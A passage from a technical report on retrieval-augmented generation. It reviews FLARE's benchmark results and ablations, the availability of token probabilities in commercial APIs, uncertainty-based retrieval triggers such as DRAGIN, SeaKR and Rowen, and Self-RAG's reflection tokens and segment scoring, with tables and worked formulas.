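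On 2WikiMultihopQA, the researchers compared FLARE with their own versions of earlier retrieval loops. "Previous sentence" follows IRCoT's rule for when to search and what to search for, and "question decomposition" follows self-ask. "Previous window" searches every 16 tokens, with those tokens as the query.

| Method | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 28.2 | 36.8 |
| Single retrieval | 39.4 | 48.8 |
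| Previous sentence | 39.0 | 49.2 |
| FLARE-instruct | 42.4 | 49.8 |
| Previous window | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| Question decomposition | 47.8 | 56.4 |
| FLARE | 51.0 | 59.7 |

FLARE scores 11.6 points higher than single retrieval, which is 58 more correct answers out of 500. The sampling error on each score is only about two points, so the choice of questions can't explain the gain. FLARE's lead over question decomposition is less certain because it is only 16 questions. Convenience is a better reason to choose FLARE over question decomposition, which needs someone to write sub-questions into the worked examples for each new task.

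The previous-sentence method gains only 0.4 F1 points over a single search here, which is surprisingly little given that Trivedi and colleagues found a gain of 13 points on the same test set in the original IRCoT experiments. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the previous sentence often concerns a different person or relation from the next one. But their version also used only two documents at a time and then discarded them, whereas IRCoT keeps up to 15 paragraphs, and the original experiments searched a much smaller collection. Jiang and colleagues say that their baselines are not exact reproductions, so the comparison is evidence about queries and timing, but rather weak evidence that FLARE beats IRCoT as a complete system.

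The gains are smaller on the other test sets. In the hinted version of ASQA, the prompt tells the model how the question is ambiguous.

| Test set | Score | No search | Single retrieval | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Exact match | 72.9 | 68.6 | 77.3 |
| ASQA | Exact match | 33.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with hints | Exact match | 40.1 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp | UniEval | 47.1 | 52.4 | 53.4 |

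StrategyQA is the only one of these test sets on which a single search made the answers worse. The model got 167 of the 229 questions right without searching, 157 with a single search and 177 with FLARE. Many of the questions require combining everyday facts, and a search on "Would a pear sink in water?" could easily return pages on pears or on sinking that don't cover density. FLARE's low threshold on this test set lets the model do more of the reasoning without searching. The test set is small, though, and FLARE got only ten more questions right than the model did with no search.

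On ASQA and WikiAsp, most of the benefit of retrieval came from the first search. Single retrieval raised the ASQA score by 6.2 points, and FLARE added another 1.3. On WikiAsp, the figures were 5.3 and 1.0. Jiang and colleagues also gave FLARE extra help on these two datasets by combining its later searches with single retrieval. They argue that open-ended answers are harder to write and to score, and that even people often struggle to identify the ambiguity in ASQA's questions. FLARE's larger gain on ASQA with hints, 3.0 points, fits that explanation.

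The researchers tuned FLARE's confidence threshold θ and the form of its query for each test set, whereas single retrieval has no equivalent settings. They properly used development questions for this, but a user with a new kind of question would have to tune FLARE again or accept a lower score.

### Which parts of FLARE produce the gain

Searching with a draft of the next sentence accounts for 9.4 points of FLARE's 11.6-point gain in exact match over single retrieval on 2WikiMultihopQA. Jiang and colleagues tested this by searching for every sentence, with no trigger or masking, and changing only the query. Exact match was 39.0 when the query was the previous sentence and 48.8 when it was the draft of the next one. On ASQA with hints, the scores were 42.5 and 45.9.

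Experiments with longer queries from past text support the same conclusion. Previous-window queries scored 43.2 with 16 tokens, 43.6 with 32 and 40.0 with 48, while queries containing everything written so far scored 39.0. Including more past text seems to steer the search towards what the answer has already covered.

Masking adds a little more:

| Masking threshold β | Exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA |
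|---|---|
| 0 (no masking) | 48.8 |
| 0.2 | 49.8 |
| 0.4 | 51.0 |
| 0.6 | 50.6 |

The best setting scores 2.2 points, or 11 questions, above no masking. An improvement is plausible because a doubtful name could mislead the search, but the effect is about as large as the sampling error. The researchers compared masking with question generation on two datasets and found almost identical scores, with 45.7 and 46.2 on ASQA with hints and 53.4 each on WikiAsp. Masking looks like the better default because it does not need a second model.

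The trigger contributes less to FLARE's accuracy than the drafted query does. When Jiang and colleagues raised θ so that FLARE searched for a growing share of sentences, accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA levelled off at about 60% of sentences. Searching for more than that made little difference, so the trigger mainly saved searches. On StrategyQA, however, accuracy fell once FLARE searched for more than half of the sentences, and the trigger kept out passages that made the model's reasoning worse. As a general guide, they recommend searching for 40% to 80% of sentences.

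These experiments vary how often FLARE searches, but they do not test whether it chooses the right sentences to search on. A useful control would be to trigger searches on a random 60% of sentences. If that scored as well as FLARE on 2WikiMultihopQA, using token probabilities to decide when to search would add very little.

### Where FLARE did not help

Jiang and colleagues also tested FLARE on two datasets where it gave no significant gain. One was Wizard of Wikipedia, a collection of conversations whose replies draw on Wikipedia. The replies average only about 20 tokens, so they have little room for a second fact that needs its own search.

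The other was ELI5, which asks open-ended questions that need long explanations. This failure is more awkward for FLARE, which is meant to help with long answers. Single retrieval did not help on ELI5 either. The researchers cite earlier work that found ELI5 answers hard to tie to the retrieved passages and hard to score, so it is unclear whether the searches were useless or the scores could not detect their benefit.

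FLARE also does more work per answer than a system that searches once. The model generates a sentence once if it is accepted and twice if it triggers a search. At each step, the model writes 64 tokens, and the system keeps only the first sentence. Unless the system stores earlier calculations, the model must also reprocess the question and the answer so far after each search. In the original experiments, FLARE searched for 30% to 60% of sentences on average, depending on the task. That is fewer searches than IRCoT would make on the same text, but for a long answer it is still several times the work of single retrieval.

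### What the scores imply about factual errors

Assuming the model answered every question, FLARE gave 245 wrong final answers on 2WikiMultihopQA, 19% fewer than the 303 with single retrieval. On StrategyQA, the number fell from 72 to 52. At least on 2WikiMultihopQA, some answers counted as wrong will be correct but worded differently, because exact match is strict.

The reduction in hallucinations could be larger or smaller than this, because neither score counts false statements in the several sentences of reasoning the model wrote before each final answer. Yes-or-no questions are especially uninformative, because a model that reasons from a false density for pears can still correctly answer that a pear would float. The IRCoT researchers counted such mistakes by reading a sample of their model's reasoning, but there is no comparable count for FLARE.

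The longer answers are more relevant to hallucination. On ASQA, the exact match score measures whether the generated text includes the correct answers, so it detects omissions better than false additions. Jiang and colleagues also used Disambig-F1, in which a separate model tries to answer each interpretation of the question from the generated text. FLARE raised this score from 27.1 to 28.2.

UniEval automatically rates the factual consistency of the WikiAsp summaries, so its one-point rise, though small, is the paper's most direct evidence on factual errors in long text. UniEval does not count claims, so a score of 53.4 does not mean that 53.4% of the statements were true. A measure of how well the names in a summary match those in the reference rose by a similar amount, from 17.4 to 18.9.

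FActScore, published the same year, would have been a better test, but the original evaluation did not use it. The 2023 experiments therefore give good evidence that FLARE answered more multi-hop questions correctly than the same model did with a single search, but only slight evidence that it made long answers more truthful.

### Whether current models expose the probabilities

Nobody can now repeat the original experiments exactly, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 on 4 January 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists shutdown dates of September 2026 for the replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and October 2026 for gpt-3.5-turbo, which FLARE used to generate questions.

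FLARE used OpenAI's Completions API, which continues whatever text it receives, so the system could send a half-finished answer and get back the next sentence with its token probabilities. In July 2023, OpenAI labelled that interface "legacy" in *GPT-4 API general availability* and directed developers to one built around chat messages. The chat interface did not return token probabilities at the time, but OpenAI said it was working to add them.

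Developers usually receive these probabilities as logarithms, or logprobs. Whether they can still get them depends on the model:

- **OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for logprobs unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, so FLARE's trigger cannot run on them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do have it, which should make the trigger possible with reasoning switched off.
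- **Anthropic.** The company lets developers call its Claude models with software written for OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists logprobs as ignored in requests and always empty in responses. This interface also ignores the setting that FLARE-instruct used to make search requests more likely.
- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, introduced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's cloud service in July 2025. A developer on Google's forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, later found that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. The reply was that 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended.

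With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, access to logprobs does not depend on a provider's decision. The serving software vLLM has an interface compatible with OpenAI's old Completions API, and a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs output from vllm bench serve* confirms that this interface returns logprobs with each response. Developers can therefore still build FLARE as Jiang and colleagues described it, but with several leading commercial models they would need a different signal to trigger retrieval. The drafted query needs no probabilities, and it supplied most of the gain on 2WikiMultihopQA.

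## How well uncertainty predicts the need to search

FLARE's trigger treats a low-probability token as a sign that the model lacks a fact. On average, that is right. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) measures the uncertainty of an answer written from memory as the average negative log-probability of its tokens:

$$u = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(\hat{a}_t \mid q,\, \hat{a}_{<t})$$

Here *q* is the question, *â_t* is the *t*-th token of the answer and *T* is the number of tokens in the answer. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, exact match fell steadily as the cut-off rose to include more uncertain answers.

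A retrieval trigger has to decide whether to search for each question or sentence separately, so it needs confidence scores that distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model can be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence closely matches how often it is right, without providing such scores. For example, a model that gives every answer a confidence of 60% and gets 60% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check.

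### Confident errors and needless searches

A model can be confidently wrong because it learned a false or incomplete fact, or despite knowing the right answer. *HACK* (2025) separates these cases by first checking whether a model consistently answers a question correctly when asked directly, and if so, rewording the question and looking for wrong answers. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that a significant proportion of errors made despite knowing the answer remain even among a Llama model's most certain answers. A system that searches only when the model is uncertain would not search in those cases.

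Many correct answers in the same experiment also had low certainty, so a trigger would search for them unnecessarily. One cause is that several words can fit equally well, as with "attended" in the FLARE section's Biden example. Rare names cause a similar problem, because their first token can be improbable even when the model knows the name. Once the first token is written, the rest of the name is easy to predict, so a wrong name may contain only one low-probability token.

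Training a model to follow instructions can make its probabilities less useful. Next-word training tends to keep them close to the frequencies in the training text, and *SeaKR* (Yao, Qi and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that models are well calibrated at that stage. Later training rewards preferred responses and, as Kalai and colleagues argue, guessing. A model that has learned to give one firm answer may put most of its probability on that answer whether or not it is right. The main experiments below all used models with this later training, so they cannot show how much it worsened calibration.

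### DRAGIN: which uncertain words matter

DRAGIN tries to ignore uncertainty that has no bearing on the facts. Su, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *DRAGIN*, gave each generated token *t_i* the score

$$S(t_i) = H_i \cdot a_{\max}(i) \cdot s_i$$

1. *H_i* is the entropy of the model's probabilities at that position. It is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.
2. *a_max(i)* is the largest attention weight that any later token places on this one. Attention weights control how much each earlier token affects the model's next step.
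3. *s_i* is 0 for stopwords such as "the" and "of", and 1 for other words.
4. If any score exceeds a threshold, the system cuts the text at that token, searches, and lets the model continue with three new passages.

The query consists of the earlier words that received the most attention from the uncertain token. In the Biden example, "attended" could trigger a search only if later words depended heavily on it. A confident error still doesn't trigger a search, because its entropy is close to zero and the other two factors cannot raise the score.

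In one experiment, Su and colleagues isolated the timing of searches by changing only what triggered them and always using the last complete sentence as the query. They scored answers by exact match on IIRC, with two 13-billion-parameter chat models.

| When the system searches | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| FLARE's rule | 12.8 | 9.7 |
| After a fixed number of tokens | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| After every sentence | 17.1 | 10.3 |
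| DRAGIN's rule | 18.7 | 19.6 |

FLARE's rule for when to search did no better than searching on a schedule. How often it searched also depended heavily on the model. In the main experiments on IIRC, FLARE averaged 5.5 searches per question with Llama 2 and 0.3 with Vicuna. A single search on the user's question scored 19.6 and 21.7, higher than any row in the table, so repeated searching was not worthwhile on IIRC even with the best timing.

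On multi-hop questions, the complete DRAGIN system with Llama 2 13B raised exact match over a single search from 24.5 to 30.4 on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 26.3 to 31.4 on HotpotQA. FLARE scored below the single search on both, with 22.4 and 18.0.

### SeaKR and Rowen: whether repeated answers agree

Instead of examining individual words, SeaKR has the model write the same step repeatedly and checks whether its internal states agree:

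1. The model generates 20 continuations from the question and the reasoning so far, without retrieved passages.
2. For each continuation, the system records the model's internal state at the final token, as a list of numbers from the middle layer.
3. It computes how similar every pair of lists is and puts the results in a table called a Gram matrix.
4. The determinant of that matrix, slightly adjusted for numerical stability, is the uncertainty score. A score above a threshold triggers a search.

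For two lists, each scaled to length 1, the determinant before adjustment is 1 − *c*², where *c* is their similarity, so it is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Two sentences with the same meaning but different wording should have similar internal states, so differences in wording cause fewer needless searches.

SeaKR also uses the score to choose among three retrieved passages, keeping the one that leaves the model least uncertain. With Llama 2 7B, SeaKR reached an F1 of 36.0 on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 30.0 for DRAGIN and 21.3 for FLARE. Yao and colleagues found that the way SeaKR uses passages contributed more than its retrieval trigger did.

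A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all 20 continuations. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, designed Rowen for this problem. It looks for disagreement between languages and between models:

1. The model reasons its way to an initial answer, then writes six paraphrases of the question.
2. It answers each paraphrase in English and in Chinese, and a second model answers the English versions.
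3. The first model judges whether each pair of answers has the same meaning. The share of matching pairs gives one score for languages and one for models.
4. If the weighted sum of the two scores is too low, the system searches the web and the model corrects its initial answer.

Rowen raised ChatGPT's accuracy on StrategyQA from 61.4% to 75.6%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, an automatic truthfulness score rose from 47.9% to 59.3%. But even after careful tuning, Rowen's detector was right only 59.0% of the time on TruthfulQA. Two models trained on similar web pages may well share a misconception, which could explain the detector's low accuracy.

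### Adaptive-RAG and simple scores: deciding once

In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to choose a search method for each question before the main model starts its answer. The small model sorts questions into three classes: A for no search, B for one search and C for a retrieval loop. To label the training questions, the researchers ran all three methods on each one and chose the simplest that gave a correct answer. If all three failed, they labeled questions from single-hop datasets B and those from multi-hop datasets C.

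The fallback labels could train the classifier to recognise a dataset's style instead of a question's difficulty. The classifier also cannot adjust if a question that seems simple turns out to need another fact halfway through the answer.

A simpler approach is to let the model answer from memory, calculate one uncertainty score for the whole answer, and run a single search if the score is high. One such score, mean entropy, averages *H_i* over the answer's tokens. Another, lexical similarity, compares several sampled answers and treats disagreement as uncertainty. These methods search at most once, so they are not retrieval loops, but they are useful for checking whether more elaborate triggers justify their added complexity.

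### The comparison of 35 methods

Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, compared eight published methods, including three versions of Rowen, with 27 general uncertainty scores. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a BM25 retriever over Wikipedia and 500 questions from each of six datasets. SQuAD, the only dataset not covered earlier in this report, consists of questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The model did not see the original passages.

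The table gives answer inclusion as a percentage. IRCoT serves as a control because it has no uncertainty trigger.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 |
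| FLARE | 45.0 | 23.8 | 64.8 | 42.4 | 37.2 | 9.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 |
| Mean entropy | 49.8 | 31.4 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 10.0 |

FLARE scores lower than a single search on Natural Questions, SQuAD and HotpotQA, and higher on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The sampling error is about two points per score, or one point on MuSiQue, so many of the differences between methods are too small to be conclusive. FLARE's settings came from the original work, and tuning the threshold for this model might have raised its scores.

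On the multi-hop datasets, repeated searching seems to matter more than the choice of trigger. DRAGIN and Adaptive-RAG clearly beat a single search on 2WikiMultihopQA, but so does IRCoT, and the three scores differ by at most one question out of 500. Using mean entropy as the trigger cannot produce this gain because it never allows a second search.

The next table shows the average number of model calls per question, followed by the average number of searches.

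| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 | 1.0 / 0 |
| Always search once | 1.0 / 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.00 | 1.0 / 1.00 |
| IRCoT | 2.7 / 2.70 | 2.7 / 2.68 | 2.7 / 2.74 | 4.4 / 4.38 | 3.5 / 3.45 | 4.1 / 4.08 |
| FLARE | 3.1 / 2.07 | 3.1 / 2.08 | 2.1 / 1.39 | 3.9 / 2.85 | 5.1 / 4.07 | 4.1 / 3.10 |
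| DRAGIN | 4.5 / 2.24 | 4.3 / 2.14 | 4.1 / 2.06 | 5.8 / 2.92 | 5.1 / 2.56 | 6.3 / 3.15 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 2.0 / 0.98 | 2.0 / 0.97 | 1.5 / 0.54 | 5.2 / 2.64 | 4.6 / 2.34 | 3.6 / 3.63 |
| Mean entropy | 1.9 / 0.88 | 2.0 / 0.95 | 1.3 / 0.30 | 1.9 / 0.93 | 2.0 / 0.99 | 2.0 / 1.00 |

Adaptive-RAG's model calls are uncertain, because the study's appendix gives about half as many for most of the datasets.

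Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that simple uncertainty scores offer similar accuracy with much less computation. They do use far less than the loops. Compared with always searching once, however, using mean entropy to decide when to search saves few searches except on TriviaQA, and it nearly doubles the number of model calls because the model must answer from memory before the system can score its uncertainty. On Natural Questions, it produced one more correct answer per 500 questions. On TriviaQA, it avoided 70% of searches and raised accuracy by four points.

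On Natural Questions, Rowen's hybrid version scored 49.4% using about 55 model calls and seven searches per question, slightly below the score for one call and one search. Its exact match was only 0.2% because its answers were long. None of the study's measures counts false statements in an answer.

### Whether the triggers detect missing knowledge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also measured self-knowledge, a model's ability to tell the questions it can answer unaided from those it cannot. They recorded whether the model answered each question correctly without searching, then tested whether each method's uncertainty score predicted the result. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen question the model got wrong has a higher uncertainty score than one it got right. Random guessing gives an ROC-AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

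| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

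DRAGIN was close to chance at predicting the need to search on most of the six datasets, even though its answers were among the most accurate. Rowen was below chance on all six. Mean entropy was the most dependable of these methods, but its score of 0.62 on Natural Questions means it ranked 38% of pairs in the wrong order.

The test is somewhat unfair to FLARE and DRAGIN, which decide sentence by sentence whether to search. A trigger could pick the right sentences and still rank whole questions poorly. But the result undermines the claim that these systems work because they detect gaps in the model's knowledge.

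A good signal also needs a suitable threshold. SeaKR ranked SQuAD and TriviaQA questions well but searched exactly once for every one of them, so the signal saved no searches. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had kept the threshold from the original work on Llama 2 because the alternatives they tried did worse.

Even the simple scores need example questions to set a cut-off. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, final accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, but self-knowledge declined more and the methods tended to search more often.

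*LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on the same questions for an ideal trigger, which searches once if the model's unaided answer is wrong and otherwise does not search.

| | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always search once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Ideal trigger | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 |

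The difference between the rows is the share of questions that the model answered correctly from memory but got wrong after a search. On Natural Questions, that is 11.2%, or 56 questions. The best simple scores reached 51.2% there, recovering only 1.6 of the 11.2 points. Retrieval loops could do better than the ideal trigger, because a second search could help the model answer questions that it got wrong both from memory and after one search.

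### Triggers that do not use the model's confidence

Marina and colleagues tried to predict the need for a search from the question alone. They tested 27 features, including how many people view the Wikipedia pages of the people or things the question mentions, how often their names appear in a large text collection, and whether the question asks for a comparison or a count. A small classifier uses the features to predict whether a search is needed, so the language model writes only one answer.

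On each dataset, at least one group of question features came close to the simple uncertainty scores. Page views gave 49.8% on Natural Questions, matching mean entropy with half as many model calls, but the system still searched for 92% of those questions. It skipped most searches only on TriviaQA, where a single search lowered the average score anyway. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the best group of features reached 38.4%, which was lower than the loops' scores.

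*QuCo-RAG* (2025) uses the model's training text to identify what the model may not know. It searches if the question names something that rarely appears in that text, or if a generated claim connects two names that never appear together there. Because it ignores the model's confidence, it can catch some confident errors. It would probably miss the false claim that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, since many documents mention both for other reasons. It also requires access to the training text, which few commercial developers provide, or to a good substitute.

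### Triggers for long reasoning chains

Using low-probability tokens to trigger a search is harder with reasoning models. Guo and colleagues note that models such as DeepSeek-R1 can write 12,000 to 25,000 tokens before answering, and that they use much of that text to plan, check or abandon an approach. A low-probability word in such a passage doesn't necessarily mean the model is missing a fact, and searching after every sentence would require a very large number of searches.

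Their system, REALM-Retrieve, first uses a small classifier to divide the reasoning into steps, which average 127 tokens. It then gives each step *r* an uncertainty score:

$$U(r) = 0.40\,U_{\text{verb}} + 0.35\,U_{\text{ent}} + 0.25\,U_{\text{cons}}$$

*U_verb* comes from asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *U_ent* measures how ambiguously or sparsely the document collection covers the step's named entities. *U_cons* measures disagreement among three alternative continuations and applies only to critical steps. A trained policy uses the combined score and the search history to decide whether to search. None of the three signals needs token probabilities, so the method can work with commercial models that do not return them.

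Guo and colleagues also ran the control missing from the FLARE experiments by replacing the uncertainty score with a random one. They tested a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MuSiQue.

| Method | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| FLARE | 62.3 | 2.8 |
| REALM-Retrieve, random score | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| IRCoT | 65.4 | 3.4 |
| REALM-Retrieve | 71.2 | 1.8 |

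With the same number of searches, timing them by the uncertainty score raised the result by 8.5 points over random timing. This is the clearest evidence here that timing matters. FLARE's rule may contribute little on such models, since FLARE scored no higher than random timing despite making one more search. However, the comparison with FLARE is indirect because REALM-Retrieve has its own trained query writer.

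Rises in uncertainty may also be predictable. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trained a small network to predict, 8 to 16 tokens in advance, when entropy would cross a threshold, so that the search could run while the model kept writing. This cut total response time by up to 43.5% and kept answer quality within 1% of ordinary retrieval. The method saves time, but it does not address confident errors, in which entropy never rises.

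### Whether stronger models still need a trigger

A needless search wastes time and money but does little harm to the answer if the model can ignore irrelevant passages. In *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that models increasingly can. They compared giving a model ten retrieved passages with giving it only those that a trained filter classified as relevant. The scores are averages over three datasets, ASQA, ELI5 and QAMPARI (whose questions have lists of answers).

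| Model | No passages | Ten passages | Filtered passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 12.6 | 18.0 | 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3 | 26.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.5 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 21.9 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

Filtering helped Alpaca, the weakest model, by two points. It made almost no difference to GPT-4o and lowered Qwen3's score, so its main benefit for those two models was a shorter input. But the experiment tested which passages to keep after a search, not when to search, and it did not use a retrieval loop.

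The results for ELI5 alone are less favourable to the argument. On these open-ended questions, GPT-4o covered 27.3% of the reference claims from memory and 23.7% with ten passages, and Qwen3 with reasoning fell from 23.3% to 21.0%. Skipping a search could therefore still improve a stronger model's answers as well as save money.

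## How Self-RAG is trained to request and grade evidence

The triggers in the previous section use a model's uncertainty, or features of the question, to decide when to search. Self-RAG makes that decision part of the text the model writes. In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) added a small set of special words, called reflection tokens, to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained the model to write them in its answers. The model uses one type of token to request a search and the other three to grade the retrieved passage and its own text.

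### The four reflection tokens

| Token | Possible values | What the model bases it on | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Yes, no, continue | The question and the answer so far | Whether to search before the next sentence |
| Relevant | Relevant, irrelevant | The question and one passage | Whether the passage helps to answer the question |
| Supported | Fully, partially, not at all | The question, the passage and the new sentence | How much of the sentence follows from the passage |
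| Useful | 5 (best) to 1 | The question and the answer | How helpful the answer seems |

"Continue" means that the model goes on using the passage it already has.

The support token is the closest to a hallucination check, but it measures whether the retrieved passage supports the answer, not whether the answer is true. The usefulness token is designed to rate answers regardless of whether they are true, so a fluent false answer can receive the top score of 5.

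### From GPT-4's labels to the finished model

Llama 2 had no idea when to write these tokens, and paying people to label every sentence would have been expensive. Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 as the teacher, in four stages:

1. GPT-4 labelled a sample of questions, passages and answers. The researchers gave it separate instructions and worked examples for each type of token, and kept 12,594 labels for retrieval, 19,317 for relevance, 11,181 for support and 3,831 for usefulness.
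2. They trained a copy of Llama 2 7B, the critic, to predict GPT-4's labels.
3. The critic added reflection tokens to 145,619 existing pairs of instructions and answers.
4. They trained a second Llama 2 model, the generator, on the annotated text. This is the model that answers questions.

About 92,000 of the pairs in stage 3 contain general instructions, such as a request for a poem about a sunset. The rest come from factual datasets, including Natural Questions and ASQA. For each pair, the critic first predicts whether the answer needs evidence. If it does, the system goes through the answer sentence by sentence, retrieves passages where the critic predicts they are needed, and has the critic grade each one. It then picks the highest-ranked passage that is relevant and at least partly supports the sentence, and inserts it before that sentence. If no passage qualifies, it picks one at random.

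In one of the finished training examples, the question is when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out. The text consists of a request to search, a passage about the season, the grade "relevant", the answer "October 23, 2016", the grade "fully supported" and a usefulness score of 5.

To build the generator's training data, the system retrieved evidence for existing answers and favored passages that supported them. The data therefore probably contains a smaller share of unsupported sentences than the generator's own output, which could make the generator predict "fully supported" too often.

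The generator's training is ordinary next-word prediction:

$$\max_{M}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y,\,r)}\, \log p_M(y,\, r \mid x)$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y* the answer, *r* the reflection tokens and *M* the generator. The calculation leaves out the words of the retrieved passages, so the model learns to use passages rather than write them. After training, the generator predicts all four tokens without the critic. This takes much less compute than reinforcement learning from human feedback, which runs a separate grading model throughout training.

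### How Self-RAG writes an answer

Self-RAG treats each sentence as one segment and repeats these steps:

1. The generator assigns probabilities to the values of the retrieve token. The system searches if

$$\frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})} > \delta$$

2. The retriever takes the question and the previous sentence as its query, and returns several passages (five or ten in the experiments).
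3. For each passage separately, the generator predicts a relevance grade, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and grades that sentence for support and usefulness. It can process all the passages in parallel.
4. The system scores every candidate and keeps the two best partial answers. Each of them then goes through the same steps.
5. When the answers are complete, the system returns the one with the highest score.

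This is a beam search with a width of two. The system keeps two partial answers, so a slightly weaker first sentence can still be chosen if it leads to a better second one. This also takes more computation, because two partial answers and five passages can produce ten candidates for every sentence kept. If the system doesn't retrieve passages, the generator writes the next sentence from memory and grades only its usefulness.

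Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most tasks, so the system searches unless "no" is at least four times as likely as "yes". For ASQA they set it to 0, which makes the system search every time.

Self-RAG bases its query on text it has already written, as IRCoT does, whereas FLARE uses a draft of the next sentence. Self-RAG writes each candidate sentence from a single passage, so it can combine facts from two passages only if an earlier sentence already states the first fact.

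### The segment score

The score for a candidate sentence *y_t*, written from passage *d*, is

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + 1.0\, s_{\text{rel}} + 1.0\, s_{\text{sup}} + 0.5\, s_{\text{use}}$$

The first term is the probability that the generator gives to the sentence. The other three come from its grades, and the numbers in front of them are default weights, which users can change without retraining the model.

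Each grade score depends on the probabilities of all the possible grades, not just the likeliest one:

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{p(\text{relevant})}{p(\text{relevant}) + p(\text{irrelevant})}$$

$$s_{\text{sup}} = \frac{p(\text{fully}) + 0.5\, p(\text{partially})}{p(\text{fully}) + p(\text{partially}) + p(\text{none})}$$

$$s_{\text{use}} = \frac{-p(1) - 0.5\,p(2) + 0.5\,p(4) + p(5)}{p(1) + p(2) + p(3) + p(4) + p(5)}$$

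Suppose Self-RAG is answering "Why did the founder of Versus die?" and has already written that Gianni Versace founded Versus. The search returns his biography and a page on Versus that gives no cause of death. The numbers below are invented.

| | Biography | Page on Versus |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate sentence | A gunman shot him in Miami. | He died of a heart attack. |
| Probability of the sentence | 0.10 | 0.40 |
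| Relevant / irrelevant | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.60 / 0.40 |
| Fully / partially / not supported | 0.80 / 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.20 / 0.70 |
| Usefulness of 5 / 4 / 3 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.30 / 0.20 |
| *s*_rel | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| *s*_sup | 0.875 | 0.20 |
| *s*_use | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Segment score | **2.25** | **1.525** |

For the biography, the sum is 0.10 + 0.90 + 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 2.25. The true sentence scores higher than the false one, even though the model assigns the false one four times the probability.

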